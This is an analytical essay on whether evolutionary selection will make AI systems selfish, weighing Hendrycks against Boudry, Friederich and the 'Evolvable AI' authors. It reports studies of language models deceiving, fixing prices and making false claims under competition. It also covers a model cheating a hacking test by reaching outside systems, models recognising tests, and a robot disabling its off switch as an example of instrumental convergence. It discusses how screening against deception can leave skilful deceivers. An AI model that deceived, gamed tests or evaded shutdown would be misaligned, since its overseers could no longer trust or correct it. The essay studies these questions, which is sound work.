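In biology, an altruist helps another organism to reproduce at some cost to its own reproduction. Worker ants are an extreme case, since in many species they never breed and spend their lives raising the queen's young. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how genes for such behaviour can spread. The condition, now called Hamilton's rule, is

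r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings and ⅛ for first cousins. If a bird gives up one chick to help her sister raise three more, then ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so a gene for this kind of help can spread. If she does the same for a cousin, ⅛ × 3 is less than 1, and the gene declines. (Hendrycks's paper states the inequality the wrong way round, but his argument doesn't depend on it.)

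Humans are not related to AI systems, so their relatedness (r) is zero and kin selection cannot favour any help between them that reduces the helper's fitness. Hendrycks points out that people are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that nobody would want AIs to treat humans as humans treat cows. He adds that AIs will be closely related to each other, so kin selection would make them favour their own kind.

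The point about humans is right, but the conclusion about AIs needs another condition. Relatedness in Hamilton's rule is not simply overall similarity. It measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the helper's trait than a random member of the population:

r = (m − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the share of the population with the trait and m is the share among those who receive the help. Suppose a quarter of the agents in a market are copies of one model, and only those copies have a tendency to help.

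| Whom the copies help | m | r |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever they happen to meet | 25% | 0 |
| Mostly each other, because they work in the same firm | 70% | 0.6 |
| Only each other, because they recognise copies | 100% | 1 |

In the first row, the copies help their competitors as often as they would by chance, so the tendency to help gains no advantage. In the third, it can spread whenever helping benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. Near-identical copies would therefore evolve altruism towards each other only if they mostly dealt with each other or could recognise each other.

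Both conditions are realistic. Companies run teams of agents based on the same model, and Li's team cites earlier research in which language models acting as judges recognised and favoured their own writing. A copy that checks another's work could endanger people by hiding its faults, which would help keep the model in use.

The vending-machine simulation is a weak test of whether such favouritism already exists. Li and colleagues classified 2,583 emails between the competing models, looking for false factual claims, manipulation, threats and proposals to fix prices. By their main measure, the odds that an email contained one of these were 1.12 times as high when both models came from the same company, a difference that chance could easily explain. When a GPT model did the classifying, the odds were 1.71 times as high, and chance was a less likely explanation. Models were therefore not noticeably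 more honest with models from their own company. But models from one company are not identical copies, and price-fixing is a way of cooperating at the customers' expense. The simulation also involved no selection between models, so it cannot show whether favouritism would evolve.

### Reciprocity and reputation

Unrelated animals can also cooperate if each expects something in return. If an animal gives up 1 unit to do a favour and gains 3 when the favour is returned, helping benefits it on average whenever the chance of a return is above one in three. In general, that chance must exceed c/b, where c is what the helper gives up and b is now the value of the returned favour.

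Hendrycks argues that this will protect people only while they have something to offer. People seldom cooperate with ravens because ravens can do little for them, and AIs far more capable than humans might gain just as little from cooperating with us. The formula supports his argument. If the most a human could return were worth 1.1, an AI would need a 91% chance of getting it to justify helping, and if it were worth less than 1, the AI would never gain by helping.

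At present, however, humans have much to offer AI systems. They supply the chips, electricity and money, and they decide which models stay in use, much as dog breeders decided which dogs had puppies. Reciprocity should therefore favour helpful systems now, and Hendrycks's objection applies only if AI systems stop depending on humans.

Reciprocity can also spread bad behaviour. In Li's simulation, a model that had recently received a dishonest or collusive email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. The comparison was observational, but the figure was still 1.42 when the researchers compared each model only with its own usual behaviour. A population of such agents could settle into honest dealing or mutual cheating, depending on how it started.

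Reputation, which biologists call indirect reciprocity, extends the same logic to strangers. Helping benefits the helper if the chance that others learn of it is high enough. AI models have one advantage over people here, because all copies of a model share a reputation. If one copy cheats a customer and the press reports it, every copy may lose business. But reputation depends only on what people notice, so it favours appearing honest over being honest when people can't check claims.

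### Groups and morality

Selection can act on whole groups. Darwin suggested that a tribe whose members readily sacrificed themselves for the common good would defeat other tribes. Hendrycks gives two reasons why such selection would not help people. A group of AIs would include humans only if they made it more effective, because otherwise a purely AI group would win. Group selection also tends to make groups vicious towards outsiders, as chimpanzees are towards neighbouring troops.

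The first reason depends on what humans contribute, which so far is a lot. When Epoch AI left models to invent a training method on their own, the models did much worse than the human researchers, whereas a mathematician and Claude together proved the Riemann hypothesis. As long as humans keep contributing this much, groups that combine people and AI should do well. The second reason is more worrying in the case of AI than in animals, because a company can copy a successful team of agents as a unit, while a tribe can't be copied this way. Selection between teams could therefore be strong, and it would favour agents that cooperate with their own team, regardless of how they treat everyone else.

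Finally, AIs might become kinder as they become wiser. The philosopher Peter Singer has described how people gradually extended moral concern from their families to strangers and other nations, and more intelligent beings might extend it further. Hendrycks replies that this argument works only if some moral claims are true and reason can discover them, the true ones are good for humans, and AIs will act on them, and he doubts each of these conditions. An AI that wanted to maximise total pleasure might conclude that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them.

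This is a good reason not to rely on moral progress, but it has little bearing on which traits selection favours. Developers can train a model to follow moral rules without waiting for it to discover them. Whether that model spreads then depends on whether its rules attract or repel people choosing a model. Hendrycks considers incentives, trained consciences and institutions that punish exploiters more promising than the mechanisms he rejects. The theory of altruism thus gives no reason to expect that AIs will be good to people regardless of what people do, but it doesn't show that selection favours deception either, since that would require evidence about which traits succeed.

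### Training models to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, chose the one they preferred. They then trained the model on the winning version. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new items for each task and used GPT-4o to look for false claims.

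The table shows the results for the second method. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version rose above 50%.

| Model and task | Gain (percentage points) | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
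| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 56% of 925 comparisons.

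The effect sounds larger in the paper's abstract, which lists a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches. The 6.3% comes from the other training method, under which deception rose by only 5.7%.

The effect also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts. Misleading sales pitches again became more common, but disinformation about elections did not change on average, and disinformation on social media fell in three of four cases. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on versions picked at random. Some of the increase may therefore come from the training itself rather than the audience's preferences, as happened with accuracy when Pilgrim's team removed agents at random.

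Even so, the mechanism is plausible. The simulated customers saw only the pitch and could not check it, so a false claim could win a sale without any penalty. El and Zou suggest that real users, who know more and can punish fabrication, might reduce the problem. Their result is best read as evidence that competition rewards deception when buyers can't detect it.

### Agents that revise their own strategies

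In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents based on six leading models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent had information about its own real abilities, but the client, played by GPT-4o, received only the bidders' claims. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

When nobody had told the agents whether they could deceive, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after the revision, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models also won and deceived more often. In their written reflections, the agents often chose deception deliberately, and Gemini did so in 80% of its turns.

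Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rival strategy can displace once it is common. Their experiment can't establish this, because each agent revised its instructions only once. Deception was also widespread from the start, with at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions. Agents that the researchers steered towards honesty also won often, and Gemini won every contract when steered this way. But even these agents deceived in about 40% of their turns, so the experiment hardly tested honest bidding.

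Li's team did not train its models to compete or tell them to deceive, yet 12.6% of the emails contained some form of misconduct. About two-thirds of these made false factual claims, often about payments that the model could have checked in its bank records. More capable models were neither better nor worse behaved. The rate for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, which is plenty of variation for selection to act on. The study does not report whether dishonesty increased a model's earnings, so it does not provide the covariance between trait and fitness that the Price equation requires.

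It is also unclear how much of this was deliberate. Summaries of the models' reasoning were available for 218 of the suspect emails, and only 33 confirmed an intention to mislead or collude, mostly in cases of price-fixing. None of the summaries for the 131 false factual claims did. Although the summaries may leave out some intentions, many of the false claims may have been careless mistakes. A careless habit can still spread if it happens to win business.

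### How users kept GPT-4o

Selection can favour a trait that makes people reluctant to switch a system off, even without any contest between agents. Hendrycks warned in 2023 that people who relied on AIs for company would resist deactivating them, even if the AIs were becoming dangerous. Two years later, people showed similar resistance to losing GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for its warm manner.

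In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested online. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about typical users, and many complained mainly that OpenAI had taken away their choice.

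The protest worked for a while. Fortune (2026) reports that within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would keep GPT-4o for paying users and watch how many used it before deciding when to retire it. By January 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and the company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February, with a short extension for some business customers. The campaign continued after that, and 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a supporter asking OpenAI in October to publish GPT-4o's weights so that others could preserve it.

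Users' attachment therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, which counts as higher fitness, but did not prevent its removal. OpenAI says that feedback about warmth directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the trait that users had defended passed to GPT-4o's successors. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether one follows the weights or the trait.

According to VentureBeat, a critic named Terre said that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that it shaped their behaviour in ways that resisted its own retirement. That describes the effect fairly, but it does not mean that the model wanted to survive. OpenAI had trained it partly on people's preferences, people liked warmth, and some of them then campaigned to keep it, out of the kind of loyalty people can also feel to a favourite brand.

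### Traits and drives

A drive is a tendency to pursue some end by whatever means a situation offers. A model with a drive to stay in use might be warm to one user, threaten another, and copy itself elsewhere if both failed. A model that is merely warm would not threaten users or copy itself. If models are selected in a single situation where both kinds are warm, selection would not favour either, because they behave the same way.

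Ying's agents came closest to showing a drive, since they planned their lies and their deceptive strategies also worked in nine new scenarios. But every scenario was another bid for a contract, and the researchers had given the agents the goal of winning. The agents chose only the means to that goal, so they had what Samuel called subsidiary intentions.

Hendrycks expects selection to eventually give AIs a drive for fitness itself. He argues that if AIs can edit their own values, those that value anything else will lose to those that pursue fitness directly, until only the latter have any influence. Animals are a poor precedent, because evolution gave them appetites for food, sex and safety rather than a wish for descendants, and humans who use contraception still satisfy their appetite for sex. An intelligent system could gain more from a direct drive to spread, because it could look for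 new ways to do so when circumstances changed.

A system that put its own spread first would gain this advantage only if people did not select against it, and it would be hard to sell if it did so openly. Hendrycks's prediction therefore concerns systems that can rewrite their values and either hide the change or no longer need customers. The agents in these experiments could at most revise their prompts, and none gained extra copies by winning.

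## The objection that AI remains an instrument because humans do the selecting

Many people accept that machines may become more intelligent than humans but do not expect machines to replace humanity. They argue that a tool has no interests of its own, so greater ability does not make it a rival. Butler's comparison of machines to limbs was an early version of this view. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun defended it by arguing that humans seek dominance because natural selection shaped them, and that machines have no such history.

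The psychologist Steven Pinker likewise separates intelligence, the skill of finding ways to reach a goal, from the goals themselves. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish ability from power, since people and organisations decide how much power a system gets. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes Jerry Kaplan, who writes on AI, as predicting that even a superintelligent machine would just "sit there waiting for some input from us".

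The objection claims that AI systems have no wishes of their own and that people will keep them that way by choosing which ones to copy. Critics have attacked the first claim without mentioning evolution.

### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI pursuing almost any goal would have reasons to keep itself running, protect its goal from change, improve itself and gather resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated this as the instrumental convergence thesis, that AIs with very different goals would converge on seeking survival and resources as means to those goals. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which must stay switched on to do so.

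Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver the coffee, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It could disable its off switch first, with a 1% chance of damaging itself and failing. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 95% to 99%, so a robot that reasons well will do it, even if it has no fear of death or desire for power.

This argument does not depend on evolution. It would apply even to a single machine that nobody ever copied, because the machine could work out for itself that survival was useful. Natural selection requires a population, but its members need not reason. The two arguments can also lead to different predictions about behaviour. Hendrycks points out that an agent that hoards power may leave fewer copies of itself than one that gives up some of its power to create others.

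The robot's calculation holds only if the robot knows that it has a switch, can reach it, and gives no weight to the wishes of the person who wants to use it. If its goal were to fetch the coffee unless someone stopped it, disabling the switch would gain it nothing. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry objects that the thesis relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

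In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) doubts that the thesis fits current language models, because they have no fixed final goal. Users bring them millions of temporary goals, which the models contain "as a river contains water". Estep attributes the reported cases of self-preservation to the models imitating human behaviour described in their training data.

But even a temporary goal can lead a model to try to exceed its limits if it has some way around them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to pass. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach the institute's own evaluation systems.

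OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. This counts against Kaplan's picture of a machine that only waits, but it does not show that the models have a drive that outlasts the task. Natural selection could produce such a drive if it acted on AI systems as it acts on wild animals.

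### Darwinian spaces

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection does not act on AI systems in this way. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that these are only minimum requirements.

They use a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher whose stricter conditions Hendrycks also cites, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Each evolving population occupies a point in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include how faithfully traits pass to the next generation, how smoothly fitness changes as a design changes, and how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Typical cases lie in one region of the space and marginal ones lie further out. The marginal cases include empires, which can outgrow their rivals without having anything like offspring, and most computer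 viruses, which copy themselves without mutating.

Boudry and Friederich place AI some distance from the typical cases:

| Feature | Typical evolution in nature | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and recombination | Largely deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from rivals and older designs |
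| What decides which variants spread | Conditions that nobody chose | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

Only some of these differences should reassure anyone. Boudry and Friederich write that natural selection weakens when lineages borrow heavily from each other, but borrowing can also speed up adaptation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) gives the example of bacteria, which acquire antibiotic resistance by taking genes from quite different lineages. Deliberate redesign can likewise make in one step a change that would take ages to arise by mutation. The last row, on how selection is guided, matters most for whether AI becomes selfish, and Boudry and Friederich also treat it as the most important difference.

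### Domestication

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dairy cows meet this test because farmers decide which of them have calves. House cats meet it only partly, since most choose their own mates. A domesticated population that escapes and starts breeding without human control has gone feral.

By this standard, AI systems are domesticated. OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by copying itself and competing with other models. Some developers let programs vary and compete, but people still decide which results to keep.

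Domestication can produce the opposite of selfishness. Dog breeders have favoured meekness and obedience for many generations, and owners often kill dogs that attack people, or at least do not breed from them. Dogs vary, inherit their temperament and leave different numbers of puppies, so they meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to treat deceitful or power-hungry AI systems much the same way.

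Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated systems are safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select the AI systems that kill most effectively while fully controlling which ones it copies. Domestication therefore gives a reason to doubt that AI will seek dominance for itself, but it offers no protection against what owners want AI to do.

### Two senses of natural selection

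Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses the broad sense, which includes breeding, to show that selection will act on AI. He then infers that AI will become selfish, based on what selection has done to lions, cuckoos and liver flukes, which nobody bred. The inference fails if AI undergoes only the kind of selection that breeders apply to dogs.

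Hendrycks argues in an appendix that people who are nominally in control often have little real choice, because a company that picks a safer but less competitive model may lose to a rival that does not. If competition dictates what people select, he sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection.

This reply shows that people may not select the AI they would ideally like, but a competitive AI need not be selfish. A dairy farmer in a fiercely competitive market has to choose cows that give more milk, but selecting for milk doesn't make the cows seek control of the farm. Hendrycks still needs evidence that the traits that make an AI system competitive also make it selfish.

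Breeding for a useful trait does sometimes produce a selfish one. The American geneticist William Muir found in the 1990s that hens from a line bred for individual egg-laying tended to peck their cage-mates, often fatally. A line he bred by choosing the most productive groups of hens was much calmer. The breeders of the aggressive line had wanted eggs, and a hen can lay more if she bullies the others away from the food.

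Boudry and Friederich are therefore right about the gap in Hendrycks's reasoning, but human control of reproduction does not guarantee that AI will be docile. Whether it is depends on what the breeders measure and what other traits improve the score.

### Aircraft, reactors and cigarettes

Commercial competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich's main example is aviation, which has become much safer even though airlines compete. Passengers care about safety, regulators impose standards, and an airline that neglects safety can lose its business. The bombing of a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

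Their other example is nuclear power, where early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. Reactors instead became safer over the decades, and nuclear power now causes few deaths per unit of energy compared with other sources, even counting accidents.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two ways in which AI differs from earlier technologies. First, general-purpose AI can fail in far more ways than a reactor, so regulators cannot easily list the dangers in advance. They reply that its many uses will also bring many kinds of testing. Second, developers do not fully understand how their models work. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders knew nothing about DNA for most of history, yet still directed selection, even though some of their crops turned out badly, such as potatoes that became poisonous.

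Cigarettes are a less comforting comparison. Boudry himself notes elsewhere that tobacco companies designed them to be as appealing and addictive as possible. A plane crash is sudden and public, and investigators can usually trace its cause, whereas lung cancer appears decades after a smoker's first cigarette. Competition improves safety when customers can see the harm in time and care about it. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files does obvious harm, as a plane crash does, but customers may not notice in time if an agent slowly makes them dependent, as cigarettes do.

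Even in aviation, much of the improvement came from disasters. After the Lockerbie bombing killed 270 people, courts, customers and regulators could punish the airline and change the rules. If an AI system's first serious failure ended human control, nobody could do the same.

### Many breeders

The dispute moved to evolutionary biology in April 2026, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

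They write that in ecosystem scenarios, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there without anyone designing them.

Boudry agrees that undirected selection would be dangerous, so the disagreement is about how reliably humans can control AI's evolution by breeding it. The PNAS paper objects that Boudry and Friederich assume central control, even though anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Users, hobbyists and competitors then all influence which versions spread.

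In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that breeding has rarely been centrally controlled. Thousands of people produced the dog breeds and crops of medieval Europe, often without a plan. He adds that a variety of breeders makes AI systems less likely to all evolve in the same direction, because people want different things.

That is a good reply where people's wishes conflict. If half of all users prefer formal chatbots and half prefer chatty ones, their choices roughly cancel out. But nearly everyone prefers an agent that finishes its task, so selection across millions of users favors agents that finish, along with any bad habits that help them do so. Much of this selection is like what Charles Darwin called "unconscious selection", in which people kept their best animals without intending to change the breed.

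Müller's team also argues that selection takes place in several stages, so a later stage can undo an earlier one. Imagine that a company releases 90% of its honest model variants but only 60% of the manipulative ones, because it tries to weed them out. If users then copy each manipulative variant twice as often as an honest one, the numbers of copies are:

- Honest: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- Manipulative: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

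Manipulation spreads even though the company selects against it. To prevent this, the company would have to hold back more than 55% of the manipulative variants.

Boudry accepts that later users may select for harmful traits, but says that humans are still directing the selection and that the harm comes from human aims such as profit. He considers it misleading to call the resulting systems selfish. He argues that one could equally say poodles' genes manipulate people by making the dogs fluffy, but that this adds nothing to the fact that people like fluffy dogs.

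Part of this disagreement is about what "selfish" means. Boudry and Friederich call an AI system selfish if its own continued existence is one of its unconditional goals. Hendrycks calls it selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whatever its goals. An addictive chatbot is selfish in Hendrycks's sense but not in theirs. Boudry is right that such a chatbot has no plan to dominate anyone, but people could still lose influence over AI through many small choices, without anyone intending that result.

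### Breeding for intelligence

Farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk, wool and meat, which do not help the animals escape. AI companies select for cognitive ability, which the PNAS paper warns is "closing the very gap that enables human control". HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that thousands of years of breeding have made animals easier to control, while selecting AI for intelligence will make it better at deceiving people. No breeder has ever raised an animal more intelligent than humans, so the history of domestication cannot show whether people would keep control of AI by selecting it.

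Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for greater ability for decades, and they now easily beat every grandmaster, but they are no harder to control. He argues that a desire for self-preservation or dominance does not come with cognitive ability; someone must program it, or it must arise through thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs refute the idea that any increase in ability brings a wish to escape. They are much weaker evidence on whether an increase in ability makes escape easier, because a chess program has no information about its operator or the computer it runs on, and skill at chess does not help anyone break into a network. General-purpose models learn to write code, find security flaws and persuade people, all of which could help them evade control.

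The chance that a system escapes control is the chance that it tries, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Domestication might reduce attempts from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 10,000. If greater ability meanwhile raised the success rate from 1% to 50%, the risk per task would still rise fivefold. For a chess program, both probabilities are practically zero.

Developers could compensate by making attempts rarer still, or by restricting what a capable model can access. But *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) points to a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. For example, an agent that asks permission before every step is easy to supervise, but customers may prefer one that works without interrupting them.

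### What breeders can see

The July reply also argues that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", biologists' term for an organism's observable traits. Boudry answers that breeders always did this. They bred dogs for thousands of years knowing only how the dogs looked and behaved.

Testing behaviour is less reliable when the failures that matter are rare. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, the chance that 1,000 independent tests reveal no failure is

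0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

The model would probably pass, then fail about 100 times in its first million uses. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. A dog breeder can tolerate this uncertainty because one bad dog cannot do much harm.

Tests are also misleading if a system behaves differently during them. Computer simulations produced examples of this long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, published by Joel Lehman and colleagues in 2018, collects such cases. In some, simulated creatures met the letter of a criterion but not its purpose. For instance, researchers who selected creatures for speed got tall ones that fell over, since falling covers ground quickly.

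In another case from the collection, Charles Ofria studied small programs that copied themselves inside a computer. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each new mutant separately and deleted any that was faster than its parent. The population's copying rate kept rising anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received inputs that appeared only in the test.

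Ofria then made the test inputs resemble normal ones. The programs evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment.

These programs were far too simple to understand that anyone was testing them. Mutants that happened to stop copying during the test survived it, and those that then copied themselves quickly outside the test spread. This differs from pure breeding because the programs reproduced on their own and Ofria only removed some of them. A developer who controls every copy is in a stronger position than Ofria was. But the developer decides whether to release a model based largely on how it behaves in tests, while its spread once it is on sale depends on how it behaves in use.

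Modern models can also recognise tests through reasoning. Anthropic reported in 2025 that, in tests of whether its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed its developers' intentions, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. This makes good behaviour in the tests weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, though it does not prove that the model would have behaved worse. Running more trials of the same kind would not solve this problem.

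Developers can miss a trait even when a model does nothing to hide it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. Its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI thought extra training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. Training can therefore strengthen a trait that nobody selected on purpose and that the usual checks do not catch. OpenAI also describes how its long-running model, during limited internal use, failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

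Unlike dog breeders, developers can read a model's written reasoning, examine its internal workings and run the same copy thousands of times. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts to examine how these methods could become less reliable as models improve. At present, Boudry's comparison with dog breeding makes selection by observed behaviour look safer than it is, because dogs do not adapt to the test.

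### Whether deception presupposes selfishness

An intelligent system that already wanted to survive might pretend to be docile so that people would keep it. Boudry and Friederich agree that this could happen, but they consider it a circular explanation of how selfishness evolves, because the system must already be selfish to have a motive to pretend. In a Darwinian explanation, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing it and selecting against it.

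The PNAS paper answers that existing models already show some ability to deceive, making it harder for people to tell which systems are safe. Boudry replies that models trained on human writing produce deceptive text when the situation calls for it, much as they produce declarations of love in a romance. He adds that AI companies retrain models that deceive, so deception probably lowers fitness.

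Müller and colleagues respond in July that deception, whether it came from evolution or from training, gives a system leverage over people. Boudry says in his rejoinder that real deception has to serve some interest. A moth's false eye-spots serve its genes, because the genes' survival depends on fooling predators. He argues that a deployed language model's future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

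The charge of circularity is fair against an explanation that begins with a scheming AI. But Ofria's programs evolved to behave differently when tested without first wanting to survive, so selection can produce deceptive behaviour from accidental differences. Boudry's claim about language models is also too general. El and Zou trained their models on whichever sales pitch the simulated customers preferred, so a false statement that won a customer did affect the next version.

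Retraining against deception also affects different kinds of deception unequally, because companies can remove only what they detect. Take 1,000 variants, of which 90 deceive clumsily and 10 deceive skilfully, and a screening test that catches 90% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the skilful ones:

| | Honest | Clumsy deceivers | Skilful deceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 900 | 90 | 10 |
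| After one round | 900 | 9 | 9 |
| After two rounds | 900 | about 1 | about 8 |

Screening reduces deceivers from 10% of the population to about 1%, but those that remain are mostly the skilful ones. A company that looked only at its detection figures would miss this and think it had nearly solved the problem. The PNAS team compares the effect to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones.

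If skilful deception brings no advantage in use, repeated screening will slowly eliminate it. But if users make 1.2 copies of each skilful deceiver for every copy of an honest variant, the deceivers will spread even if screening catches 10% of them each round. The weakly constrained agents in the earlier example had the same advantage. Boudry is right that nobody has shown this happening over many generations of real models. He also points out that companies retrain deceptive models, but that does not rule it out, since retraining is what removes the clumsy deceivers.

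### Precaution and measurement

The July reply relies partly on the precautionary principle, the rule that people should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious or irreversible threat. Müller and colleagues argue that policy should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts consider the collapse of society possible.

Boudry objects that precaution can do harm. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which led countries to burn more fossil fuel, and for the suspension of a COVID vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. He accepts that truly catastrophic risks may deserve special treatment and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

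Precaution could justify regulating AI even if the argument from natural selection were probably wrong, so the case for precaution is not evidence that the argument is right. Establishing that it is right requires knowing how close a particular system is to evolving outside human control.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose examining the whole system around a model to determine whether it can create copies, whether changes to its prompts, memory or code persist, how new variants arise, what makes some variants succeed, and which outside tools it can use. They also want developers to record each system's ancestry. These records could reveal a trait that grows a little with every version, as Ofria's tracking did, even if each version passed its own test.

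### When AI systems design their successors

Müller's team thinks some current research is moving away from human-directed selection, and points to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents rewrite their own code. Boudry replies that people chose the programming tests that determine which of these agents have offspring. He is right about that system, because its agents can change their code but not those tests.

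More advanced systems might also set the standard for selection. Boudry and Friederich expect that AI systems able to redesign themselves would plan their own evolution, and ask why a superintelligent system would submit to slow, clumsy, blind selection. They see this as continuing a long trend. Medicine and birth control have weakened natural selection among humans, breeders direct the evolution of farm animals, and people now deliberately revise laws and languages that once changed without a plan.

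If they are right, selection will be directed, but not by humans. The comparison with dogs was reassuring because people were the breeders and wanted friendly dogs. If an AI system is the breeder, its successors will have the traits it selects for, and human wishes will matter only as far as the system preserves them.

Human wishes could be lost gradually. Suppose each generation of AI designs the next, and each has a 1% chance of introducing a lasting error into the standards it received. The chance that the original standards survive n generations is 0.99ⁿ, or about 90% after 10 generations and 37% after 100. People could correct such errors between generations if they noticed them. But Hendrycks expects pressure away from the original standards, because the systems least constrained by their original programmers would improve fastest and drift furthest from what those programmers intended.

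Even if every AI system planned ahead, that would not mean anyone had planned the whole process. Intelligent people run companies and plan ahead, but nobody plans which companies will be in the market in 50 years. Competing AI designers could likewise each choose their successors carefully, while the designers whose successors gained the most computing power became more common. Boudry and Friederich's prediction that blind selection will fade is therefore most plausible for a single AI designer, or for several that coordinate.

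Estep describes how people might give up the role of breeder without any system taking it from them. Companies already pursue the aims on Omohundro's list for their models. They protect the models from attack, prevent rivals from copying them, improve them, and buy chips and electricity for them. As the models become more capable, companies delegate more of this work to them. On this account, AI can gradually stop being an instrument, even if it never has the goal of taking control.

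Estep's evidence comes from Anthropic. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, up from a few per cent before February 2025, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. Anthropic also said that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that it would not inevitably become able to.

The 80% figure measures who writes the code, not who decides what to keep. An editor who writes nothing still controls a magazine if he can reject any article. A better measure of how far humans direct the selection would be how often reviewers reject an AI system's proposals for its successor and how many of the serious faults in those proposals they catch.

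## Whether AI systems could reproduce outside human control

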